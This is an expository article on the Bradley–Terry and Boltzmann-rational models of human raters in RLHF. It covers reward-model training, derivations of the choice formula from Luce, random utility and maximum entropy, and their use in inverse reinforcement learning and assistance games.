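# Boltzmann rationality and the Bradley–Terry model as the model of human raters in RLHF

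## Reward models, raters and the formula that connects them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that a programmed rule assigns to an output or a course of behaviour, with higher numbers for more wanted results. For many tasks, such as answering helpfully or summarising faithfully, nobody knows how to write that rule, but most people who see two answers side by side can say which is better. In RLHF, raters choose between pairs of outputs, a neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the network's score replaces the programmed reward.

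Raters choose between responses, but training requires a numerical reward, so a developer must assume how a rater's choice depends on the reward. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that is also used to rank sports teams and consumer products. It is the two-option case of a broader model of people as noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational", in which a person tends to pick the better option but makes mistakes more often when the options are close in reward.

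### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state and takes an action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions for agents of every kind, including robots and game players.

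Language models are a simpler case. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the policy is the language model, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The trajectory then consists of one prompt x and one response y, and the reward is a single number r(x, y).

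In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure that became standard, which they used at OpenAI to make InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained model, on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. This gave them a starting policy that could follow instructions to some extent. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, raters from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses. Each ranking yields pairwise comparisons, six from four responses and 36 from nine.

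They trained the reward model on those pairs. It is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Finally, they trained the policy against the reward model on a further 31,000 prompts, without raters. The policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy in small steps towards responses with higher scores.

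Each record in the comparison data contains little information. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The reward model receives only the prompt, the two responses and a mark on the one the user preferred. It doesn't receive the reason for the preference, and usually doesn't receive its strength. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an interface that let raters indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. The developers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

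The policy does not chase the score alone. During the last stage it maximises

r(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and λ sets the weight of the second term. (Many papers write β for this weight, a letter needed below for something else.) Averaged over the policy's responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores have some claim to be right.

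With the penalty in place, the optimal policy π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ). So if one response scores higher than another by some gap, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap/λ). With λ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, the odds rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. The policy therefore depends on the size of the gaps in the learned reward as well as the order in which it ranks the responses, and a small error in the reward can cause a large error in the policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also notes that policy optimisation can magnify errors that look minor while the reward is being learned.

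Parts of RLHF have changed since InstructGPT. PPO uses a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), recent pipelines often omit the critic and instead compare several responses to the same prompt with each other. The objective with its KL penalty is still the one above, and the reward model still learns from pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula.

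### The formula, read forwards

Suppose that responses a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b). Under the Bradley–Terry model a rater chooses a with probability

P(a over b) = exp(β r(a)) / [exp(β r(a)) + exp(β r(b))].

The rationality coefficient β says how sharply choices follow reward. At β = 0 the rater tosses a coin, and as β grows the rater comes ever closer to always taking the better response. Reward modelling usually sets β to 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(a)) leaves

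P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The two rewards now appear only as a difference. With β = 1 the curve gives these values:

| Reward gap r(a) − r(b) | Probability of choosing a | Odds in favour of a | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
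| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 174 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 347 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 | 521 |

At a reward gap of −1 the probability is 0.27, which is one minus the probability at +1. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. The probability is most sensitive to the gap when it is near one half. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only seven.

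The last column of the table refers to Elo, the chess rating system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues explained the formula by this comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they fitted it to people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A difference in reward predicts how often a rater picks one clip over the other, just as a difference in Elo points predicts how often one player beats another. The two scales differ only in their units. Elo's formula has a base of 10 and a divisor of 400 where Bradley–Terry has the base e, so one unit of reward is worth 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The Anthropic paper uses this to convert between its reward model's scores and the win rates of whole chatbots.

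A chess player's rating rests on a long record of games, whereas a response in the InstructGPT data took part in between three and eight comparisons, all on one prompt. The policy will also later write responses that no rater has seen. A table of ratings would have no entries for these, so the reward model has to compute the score from the text.

Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap and each rater chose independently by the formula, that rate would correspond to an 84% chance of choosing the better response and a gap of about 1.6. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real pairs vary. It also assumes that raters disagree because they make mistakes. Raters who want different things would disagree too, and we can't tell the two causes apart from the agreement rate alone.

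Anthropic's researchers tested the formula by sorting held-out pairs by the gap between the reward model's two scores, then comparing σ(gap) with the share of pairs in which the rater chose the higher-scoring reply. The two matched very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that raters chose the higher-scoring reply somewhat more often than its scores implied. These results give only limited support for the formula, because training pushes predicted frequencies towards observed ones whatever the cause of the choices, and an average over many raters can follow the curve even when no single rater does. The test also covers only replies like those in the data, and the researchers report significant failures once training pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

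### The formula, run backwards

RLHF infers the unknown rewards from the raters' choices by maximum likelihood. Among all candidate reward functions, it selects the one under which the observed choices have the highest probability.

A single pair shows how it works. Let raters compare a and b 100 times and choose a 73 times, and write d for the unknown gap r(a) − r(b). With β = 1 the log-probability of the data is

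73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d).

Its slope with respect to d is 73 − 100 σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the best estimate is d = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If all 100 raters had chosen a, there would be no best estimate, because every increase in d would make the data more likely. Christiano and colleagues, like most people who fit large networks, added a penalty on large parameters, which among other things helps keep such gaps from growing without limit.

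With many pairs the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add up. Reversing the sign turns the quantity to be maximised into a loss to be minimised, and each recorded choice contributes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.05 if the reward model scores the chosen response 3 units above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if the chosen response is 3 units below. The strength of the correction equals 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the probability the model gave to the rater preferring the rejected response, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of text features, this procedure is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

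Adding up logarithms in this way treats every choice as independent evidence. The InstructGPT pairs were not independent, since up to 36 of them came from one person's ranking of one set of responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the reward model can learn only those differences. Adding 5 to the reward of every response leaves each difference, each probability and the loss unchanged. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, and a score of 2 on a question about cooking and a score of 1 on a question about tax law do not mean that the cooking answer was better. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and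 colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their raters' demonstrations. The choice does not harm the policy, because adding the same constant to every response to a prompt does not change which responses score higher.

Raters' choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap between two responses, so setting β to 1 fixes the unit of reward by convention. This unit matters in the last stage of training, where λ weights the KL penalty against the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ.

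### A model of the rater inside the loss

RLHF is one of several ways to infer a reward from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observations of how someone acts to look for the reward function that their actions serve. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). The robot has to learn it from the human's actions during the game. Christiano and colleagues noted that their own method fits this framework, with a human who can only state preferences.

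In all these settings, the inference needs a human model, which is an assumed probability of each human choice given the reward. RLHF uses one to learn the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry formula as a probabilistic model of the person who supplies the labels, and the pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of that formula. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that solving an assistance game requires a human model "unlike RLHF", but they mean a model that predicts how a user will respond to the assistant's actions, which RLHF does not use to train its policy.

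The reward gap inferred from a set of choices depends on the assumed model of the rater. Suppose raters choose a over b in 94 comparisons out of 100. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the reward gap is ln(94/6), or 2.75. If raters are twice as sensitive to reward differences, with β = 2, the same choices imply a gap of 1.38. Christiano and colleagues used another model, in which a rater answers at random 10% of the time and follows the formula otherwise, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. The expected share choosing a is then 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05, where d is the reward gap, and 94 choices out of 100 imply a gap of 4.49. No gap could fit a count of 97, because the expected share under this model never exceeds 95%.

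Those hundred choices don't determine which of the three gaps is right. More data would resolve some of the ambiguity. If no response ever won more than 95% of its comparisons, however lopsided the pair, that would suggest that some answers are random. But more data would not distinguish β = 1 from β = 2, which predict identical choices once the rewards are rescaled. All three calculations also assume that raters respond to the reward the developer has in mind, and not to something else, such as a response's length or confident tone. Any reward inferred from RLHF data therefore depends on both the choices and an assumption about the people who made them.

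## Three derivations of the choice formula

Psychologists and statisticians were turning choices between pairs into scores long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person who compares two stimuli, such as two tones, has a fluctuating impression of each and picks whichever is stronger at that moment. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else. His 1929 paper gave each player a positive strength w and set the chance that player a beats player b at

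w(a) / [w(a) + w(b)].

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the same rule independently in 1952, and it is now named after them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations, including one based on the custom in pub pool that the winner stays on.

We can write any positive weight w as exp(βr), which turns Zermelo's rule into the formula that reward modelling uses. This substitution alone gives no reason to think that r is a reward measuring how much the rater wants the response. Luce's choice axiom, random utility and maximum entropy each derive the formula from different assumptions about the chooser.

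### The product rule for odds

The formula constrains choice probabilities only when there are at least three options. Suppose a beats b with odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c with odds of 3 to 1. Under the formula, odds are ratios of strengths, so w(a) is twice w(b), and w(b) is three times w(c). That makes w(a) six times w(c), so a must beat c with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. With β = 1, the reward gaps are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 3 = 1.10, which add up to ln 6 = 1.79.

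The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the product rule also implies the formula. If the rule holds for every three options, we can pick any option c as a reference point and define r(a) as the log odds that a beats c. The odds of a over b are then the odds of a over c divided by the odds of b over c, which is exp(r(a) − r(b)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so the product rule and the formula are equivalent for pairs.

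A single pair is always consistent with the formula, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap. Three options have three pairwise probabilities but only two independent reward gaps, so under the formula any two of the probabilities determine the third. An InstructGPT ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs but only eight independent gaps.

### Luce's choice axiom

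R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, considered choices from sets of any size in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Under his choice axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If 60% of diners order soup, 30% salad and 10% pie, then on a day without pie, two thirds should order soup and one third salad, because the odds between soup and salad stay at 2 to 1.

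Let T be the full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. The axiom is

P(a from S) = P(a from T) / Σ P(b from T), summing over every b in S.

If we define w(a) as P(a from T), the chance of choosing a from any set is w(a) divided by the sum of the weights in that set. Setting w = exp(βr) gives the Boltzmann-rational rule for any number of options, which is the Bradley–Terry model when there are two. The choice probabilities determine the weights only up to a common multiplier, which corresponds to an arbitrary constant added to every reward.

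Luce's derivation assumes very little about how people make choices. It involves no noise or mistakes, only a weight for each option, which is divided by the menu's total weight to give the probability of choosing that option. For the same reason, it does not connect r to what the person wants. Someone whose weights were proportional to the square of each response's value to them would also satisfy the axiom. If three responses were worth 1, 2 and 4 to this person, the weights would be 1, 4 and 16, and a developer who fitted the formula with β = 1 would infer two equal gaps of 1.39 where the true gaps are 1 and 2. The inferred order would be right, but the inferred rewards would make the middle response as good as a coin toss between the other two, when the person values the coin toss at 2.5 and the middle response at 2. In RLHF the policy would inherit this error, since it depends on the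 sizes of the gaps.

### Random utility

Random utility models keep Thurstone's idea that an option's apparent value fluctuates. On each occasion, the apparent value is the option's reward plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest apparent value. The distribution of the noise determines the choice formula. Bradley–Terry follows if the noise is independent across options and has a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, called the double exponential in older papers).

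Gumbel noise falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). The apparent value of option a is the noise shifted by r(a), so it falls below x with probability exp(−w(a)e^(−βx)), where w(a) = exp(β r(a)). To find the chance that a looks better than b, take each value x that a might have, multiply its probability density by the chance that b falls below x, and integrate:

∫ β w(a) e^(−βx) exp(−[w(a) + w(b)] e^(−βx)) dx.

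Substituting t = e^(−βx) turns this into

∫ w(a) exp(−[w(a) + w(b)] t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity,

which equals w(a)/[w(a) + w(b)]. Each further option adds its weight inside the square brackets, so the same calculation gives Luce's rule for larger sets.

This chooser always takes the option that looks best at the time, and makes mistakes only by misjudging how good the options are. The coefficient β measures the precision of those judgements, whose noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β units of reward. The spread is the same for every option, so under this model a rater judges a long mathematical proof as precisely as a one-line greeting. Economists who follow Daniel McFadden, whose 1974 paper made this the standard model of consumer choice, often interpret the noise as influences on the chooser that the analyst can't observe. On that interpretation, the chooser may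 be making no mistakes.

Thurstone used Gaussian noise. The chance of choosing a is then Φ((r(a) − r(b))/(s√2)), where s is the standard deviation of the noise on each option and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. He chose the Gaussian tentatively and suggested that others try different shapes. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by W. A. Thompson and J. Singh for when the noise should be Gaussian and when it should be Gumbel. An impression that is the average of many small stimuli will be roughly Gaussian, which leads to Thurstone's model, while one that is the strongest of many stimuli will often be roughly Gumbel, which leads to Bradley–Terry. A rater who weighs everything in a response would then follow a different formula from one who reacts to its most striking feature.

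Other mechanisms also predict choices between pairs. In 1969 the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed that each option has a threshold, lower for options the animal likes more, and that a fluctuating level of excitation decides between them. When the level passes only the lower threshold, the animal picks that option. When it passes both, the animal picks at random, and when it passes neither, the process starts again. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that for pairs this model makes the same predictions as random utility with exponentially distributed noise. Each of the three models has its own rule for combining odds:

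| Model | Chance of a over c, if a beats b 2 to 1 and b beats c 3 to 1 | Chance of c over a, if a beats b and b beats c 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 85.7% | 1 in 401 |
| Thurstone, Gaussian noise | 86.5% | 1 in about 2,400 |
| Dawkins, thresholds | 83.3% | 1 in about 220 |

Telling the first two figures in the middle column apart at two standard errors would take about 7,000 comparisons of a with c, even if we knew the other odds exactly. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's extensive pair data very well. The models disagree much more about lopsided pairs, where upsets are so rare that it is hard to estimate their frequency from the data. The choice of formula therefore affects the inferred reward most for pairs where one response is far better than the other.

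Yellott also asked whether Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that produces Luce's rule. It is not when people choose between two options, because only the difference between the two noise terms affects the choice. Bradley–Terry requires that difference to follow a logistic distribution, which some non-Gumbel noise also achieves, though Yellott thought the known example was too complicated to tempt anyone to base a theory of choice on it. Even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit to pairs would therefore not show that raters' judgements contain Gumbel noise. If the rule must also hold for choices from three options, only Gumbel noise produces it. McFadden had already proved uniqueness for larger sets under an extra assumption about the noise. Yellott later found two other noise distributions that give the same choice probabilities as each other even with three options, which refuted a broader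 conjecture of his but did not affect the Gumbel result.

### Maximum entropy

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential rule from the idea that people satisfice, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option. They assume that the chooser's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by an amount ε. Many probability distributions over the options meet that condition. Jeon and colleagues select the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which measures how uncertain the outcome is. E. T. Jaynes had argued for this procedure in general, because the highest-entropy distribution adds no information beyond the stated constraint.

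The calculation uses Lagrange multipliers. The probabilities must add up to 1, with multiplier μ, and the expected reward must equal the best reward minus ε, with multiplier β. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives

−ln p(c) − 1 + β r(c) + μ = 0,

so p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)). The rationality coefficient β takes whatever value makes the expected reward come out right, and it falls as the tolerated error grows. For three options worth 0, 1 and 2, an error of 0.15 gives β = 2, an error of 0.43 gives β = 1, and an error of 1, which is what random choice would cost, gives β = 0. If the error is larger still, β is negative and the chooser favours the worse options.

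This derivation starts from the reward and derives the exponential, whereas Luce's argument starts from choice frequencies and defines r from them. But the derivation has a gap when there are only two options. If the better option's reward is higher by d and the chooser takes the worse one with probability q, the expected loss is qd. Fixing the loss at ε therefore fixes q at ε/d, so only one distribution is possible and maximizing entropy has no effect.

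A fixed ε also doesn't give the same β for every pair. With ε = 0.25, a gap of 4 implies β = 0.68, a gap of 1 implies β = 1.10, and a gap of 0.5 implies β = 0. At a gap of 0.3, the chooser would have to pick the worse option 83% of the time to lose 0.25 on average. Reward modelling uses one β for all pairs, and to derive that we have to constrain the chooser's average loss over the whole collection of pairs. A single multiplier then applies to all of them, and the chooser makes most of its mistakes on pairs with a small gap in reward.

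In the 1980s, the statisticians R. J. Henery and Harry Joe derived Bradley–Terry by maximising entropy under a different constraint, that each option's expected number of wins equal the number it had actually won. Hamilton and colleagues also describe this derivation. It doesn't involve reward, and the scores appear only as multipliers in the calculation. Luce doubted that maximum entropy applied to choice. Analysts use the principle to decide what to assume when information is missing, but people need not choose the way an uninformed analyst would assume.

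### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classical objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review. His example used a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors, but the objection became famous in a version about commuting. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option now has a probability of one third. Adding a bus that differs only in color has therefore reduced the probability of driving from a half to a third. We would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, which makes the odds between the car and the blue bus 2 to 1.

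Luce had limited his claim in a way that partly answers the objection. He thought that people often make complex decisions in stages, and that the result may depend on how they group the options. A commuter who first decides between car and bus, and only then between colours, would drive half the time. Random utility theorists can instead drop the assumption of independent noise. If the same noise affects both buses, adding the second bus does not make the commuter less likely to choose the car. Economists' nested logit model builds in such correlation by grouping similar options. In Amos Tversky's 1972 theory, choosers pick a desirable feature and eliminate every option that lacks it, so the two buses are kept or eliminated together until colour matters. Blavatskyy (2023) weakened the independence principle itself to build a model that accommodates Debreu's example.

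All these replies give up Luce's rule for sets that contain near-duplicates. Yellott found a weaker principle that is easier to defend. If someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk is instead offered ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Among random utility models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only the Gumbel model has this property for any number of copies. But the principle applies only when every option has the same number of copies, so it doesn't cover the red bus example, which duplicates just one option.

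When a rater sees only two responses, no third response can take choices away from either, so the original objection does not arise. Similarity can still lead the product rule to predict the wrong odds. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a typo, and raters prefer the clean version 19 to 1. Suppose also that the version with the typo ties with an answer that takes a quite different approach. The product rule then implies that the clean version should beat that other answer 19 to 1 as well. But if a rater is torn between the two approaches, fixing a typo is unlikely to sway them that much.

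The Bradley–Terry model fails here because the noise in a rater's judgements of similar responses is correlated. A rater's doubts about the approach affect both versions of the first answer equally and cancel when the rater compares them, so a tiny difference decides the choice. The doubts don't cancel when the rater compares either version with the other answer. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response one score for all comparisons, so to match the 19-to-1 preference it would have to score the corrected version ln 19, or about 2.94, above the one with the typo. Comparing only pairs therefore removes the effect of the menu, but the model still assumes that judgements of similar responses are as independent as judgements of different ones.

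The set of options matters again when raters rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. Treating each ranking as a set of pairs assumes that the other responses on the screen do not affect how a rater orders a and b. The original objection applies most directly to inference from demonstrations, which Jeon and colleagues treat as choices among all the trajectories a person could have taken, because these can include huge numbers of near-duplicates.

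### Why the derivations are not evidence about people

Each derivation shows that if choosers meet certain conditions, the formula describes their choices. Only evidence about raters can show whether they meet those conditions. The derivations also support the formula less than their number suggests, because several of them restate one assumption. For example, Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model follows if the number of wins contains all the information in the data about each option's strength. That condition implies the product rule, and Henery and Joe's entropy argument also relies on the number of wins, because its constraint is that the model must match the observed wins.

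The fitting procedure can also hide a failure of the product rule. Suppose raters make 1,200 independent comparisons of each pair among three responses, and prefer a to b 800 times, b to c 900 times, and a to c 800 times. The odds are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. Under the product rule, a should beat c 6 to 1, so the rule fails badly. Maximum likelihood still produces a Bradley–Terry model, which necessarily obeys the rule and predicts about 706, 806 and 894 wins, in the same order. These predictions reproduce each response's total exactly, with 1,600 wins for a, 1,300 for b and 700 for c. A developer who checked only the totals would miss that the prediction for every pair is off by about 94 wins.

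Many preference datasets do not allow that check. If one rater ranks each set of responses once, every pair has a single outcome, which is too little data to estimate the pair's odds and compare them with the product rule. The reward model can still predict held-out choices fairly well, but so might a model based on Gaussian noise or thresholds.

Experiments that involve more than a choice between two options can distinguish the theories. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978), two undergraduates sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, once under neutral conditions and once with payoffs that favoured some answers. Their judgements departed substantially from Luce's model, especially with the payoffs, but not significantly from a closely related Thurstone model with logistic noise. With only two listeners and a sound-sorting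 task, the experiment provides little evidence about how raters compare responses.

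## The noisily rational human in inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Robotics researchers used the exponential choice rule to learn rewards from demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing a task, such as driving a route or steering a robot along a path. A demonstrator chooses among many more options than a rater who sees two responses, but the same rule applies to both.

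Suppose three routes to work are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a driver with β = 1. The weights exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the driver takes the routes with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If roadworks close the third route, the probability of taking the first becomes 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, which is σ(1), the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward gap of 1.

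### Why demonstrators needed noise

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. These algorithms assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so they infer from each demonstration that no alternative has a higher reward than what the person did.

Over 100 working days, our driver would take the three routes about 67, 24 and 9 times. If every trip was optimal, each route must be at least as good as the other two, so all three are equally good. We would reach this conclusion from one trip on each route, regardless of how often the driver took each one.

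A driver who always took the first route would cause the opposite problem. Any reward function that ranks this route first, by any margin, would fit, and so would one that gives every route zero reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how early methods chose among these candidates with a max-margin heuristic, which favours rewards that put the demonstrated behaviour as far ahead of the alternatives as possible. This settles on one answer, but the driver's behaviour gives no evidence of how large the margin is.

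A noise model solves both problems. It makes a trip on the third route unlikely instead of impossible, and it lets us estimate the reward gaps from how often the driver takes each route. With β = 1, the 100 trips imply gaps of ln(67/24) = 1.03 and ln(24/9) = 0.98, close to the true value of 1. We can estimate the size of the gaps only because the driver makes mistakes, since the choices of a driver who never made any would show only which route is best. RLHF likewise depends on raters' inconsistency to estimate the size of reward gaps.

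Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write that several groups with different motivations soon converged on the Boltzmann distribution. Two of those groups' versions still influence the field, and they differ in what the person is assumed to choose.

### Choosing actions or whole routes

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2007) models each action separately. The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterward. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded actions gives the likelihood of the demonstrations under a candidate reward function. Multiplying that likelihood by a prior, the probability given to each reward function before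 seeing the demonstrations, and rescaling gives a posterior distribution over reward functions.

Suppose all three routes leave from one junction, and we consider two hypotheses equally likely. Either the driver cares about speed, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, or about scenery, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. A trip on the first route has probability 0.67 under the speed hypothesis and 0.09 under the scenery hypothesis, so the posterior probability of speed rises to 0.88. A trip on the third route the next day would bring it back to 0.5. If we assumed that the driver behaved optimally, the first trip would rule out scenery and the second would rule out speed, leaving no hypothesis.

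Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential rule differently in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They described each trajectory by features, such as minutes of driving and number of turns, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. Any policy that matches the demonstrator's feature averages, such as 30 minutes and eight turns per trip, therefore earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights.

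Many distributions over routes have those averages, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy. The calculation resembles the one for satisficing choosers, except that it has one multiplier for each feature instead of a single multiplier for the reward. Its solution is

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …),

and the multipliers w serve as the reward weights. The constraints do not mention reward, and β does not appear separately because it is absorbed into the weights. Fitting them is simple in principle. If the demonstrator's trips contain more of a feature than the model predicts, the algorithm raises that feature's weight, and it stops when the two averages agree.

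The two methods also produce different outputs. Ziebart's returns a single set of weights, while the Bayesian method returns a distribution over reward functions and needs an explicit prior. They can also assign different probabilities to the same trip. Suppose the driver meets one fork on leaving home and, on one of the two roads, another fork later. With rewards 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the models predict:

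| What the driver chooses | First route | Second route | Third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole routes, however the roads fork | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| A road at each fork, where the second and third routes start on the same road | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| A road at each fork, where the first and second routes start on the same road | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

In the middle row, the shared road has a value of 1 because the driver is assumed to take the better of its two routes. The first fork is then a choice between 2 and 1. The forks change the probabilities even though the routes and their rewards stay the same, so inferring rewards from this driver's trips would give different answers under the two models.

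Ghosal and colleagues use a "soft" action value, which treats the later choice as noisy too. At β = 1 the shared road is then worth ln(exp(1) + exp(0)) = 1.31 instead of 1, and the first route's probability returns to 0.67. They still model demonstrations as sequences of actions, because a person can't choose a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens along the way.

The red bus problem affects the model in which people choose whole trajectories. If the third route had ten variants that differed only in where the driver changed lanes, their combined weight would be 10, and the driver would take one of them half the time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) avoids this problem in a block-building task by treating placements that differ only by a shift or rotation on the ground as one action. In the one-step version of RLHF, a whole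 response is a single action, so the two models are the same.

Cognitive scientists developed the same mathematics to study how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed participants animations of a figure moving through a maze and asked which goal it was heading for. A model that assumed the figure was noisily rational and inferred its goal by Bayes' rule closely predicted the participants' answers. This suggests that observers expect others to be roughly rational, but it doesn't show that people actually choose by the exponential rule.

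### People who teach

All these methods assume that the demonstrator ignores the robot (here, any artificial agent). In an assistance game, the human knows that the robot is learning and can teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore did not specify the human's policy in advance when they introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The policy may depend on the reward and on everything that has happened so far, and solving the game means finding the best pair of policies for the human and robot together.

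In their example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below a half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the two items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.02 less and the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Counting the items both of them make, one of each is the better demonstration whenever 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

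Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human steering a robot around a grid, using 500 random reward functions, while the robot learned by Ziebart's method. Expert demonstrations went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. Demonstrations designed to teach also visited other good places, and the robot earned more reward afterwards. The researchers then varied the β that the robot assumed. It did best at an intermediate value, so assuming some noise helped even though the simulated human was teaching on purpose. With β near 0 the robot learned nothing from the demonstration, and with a very high β too many reward functions had the same optimal path.

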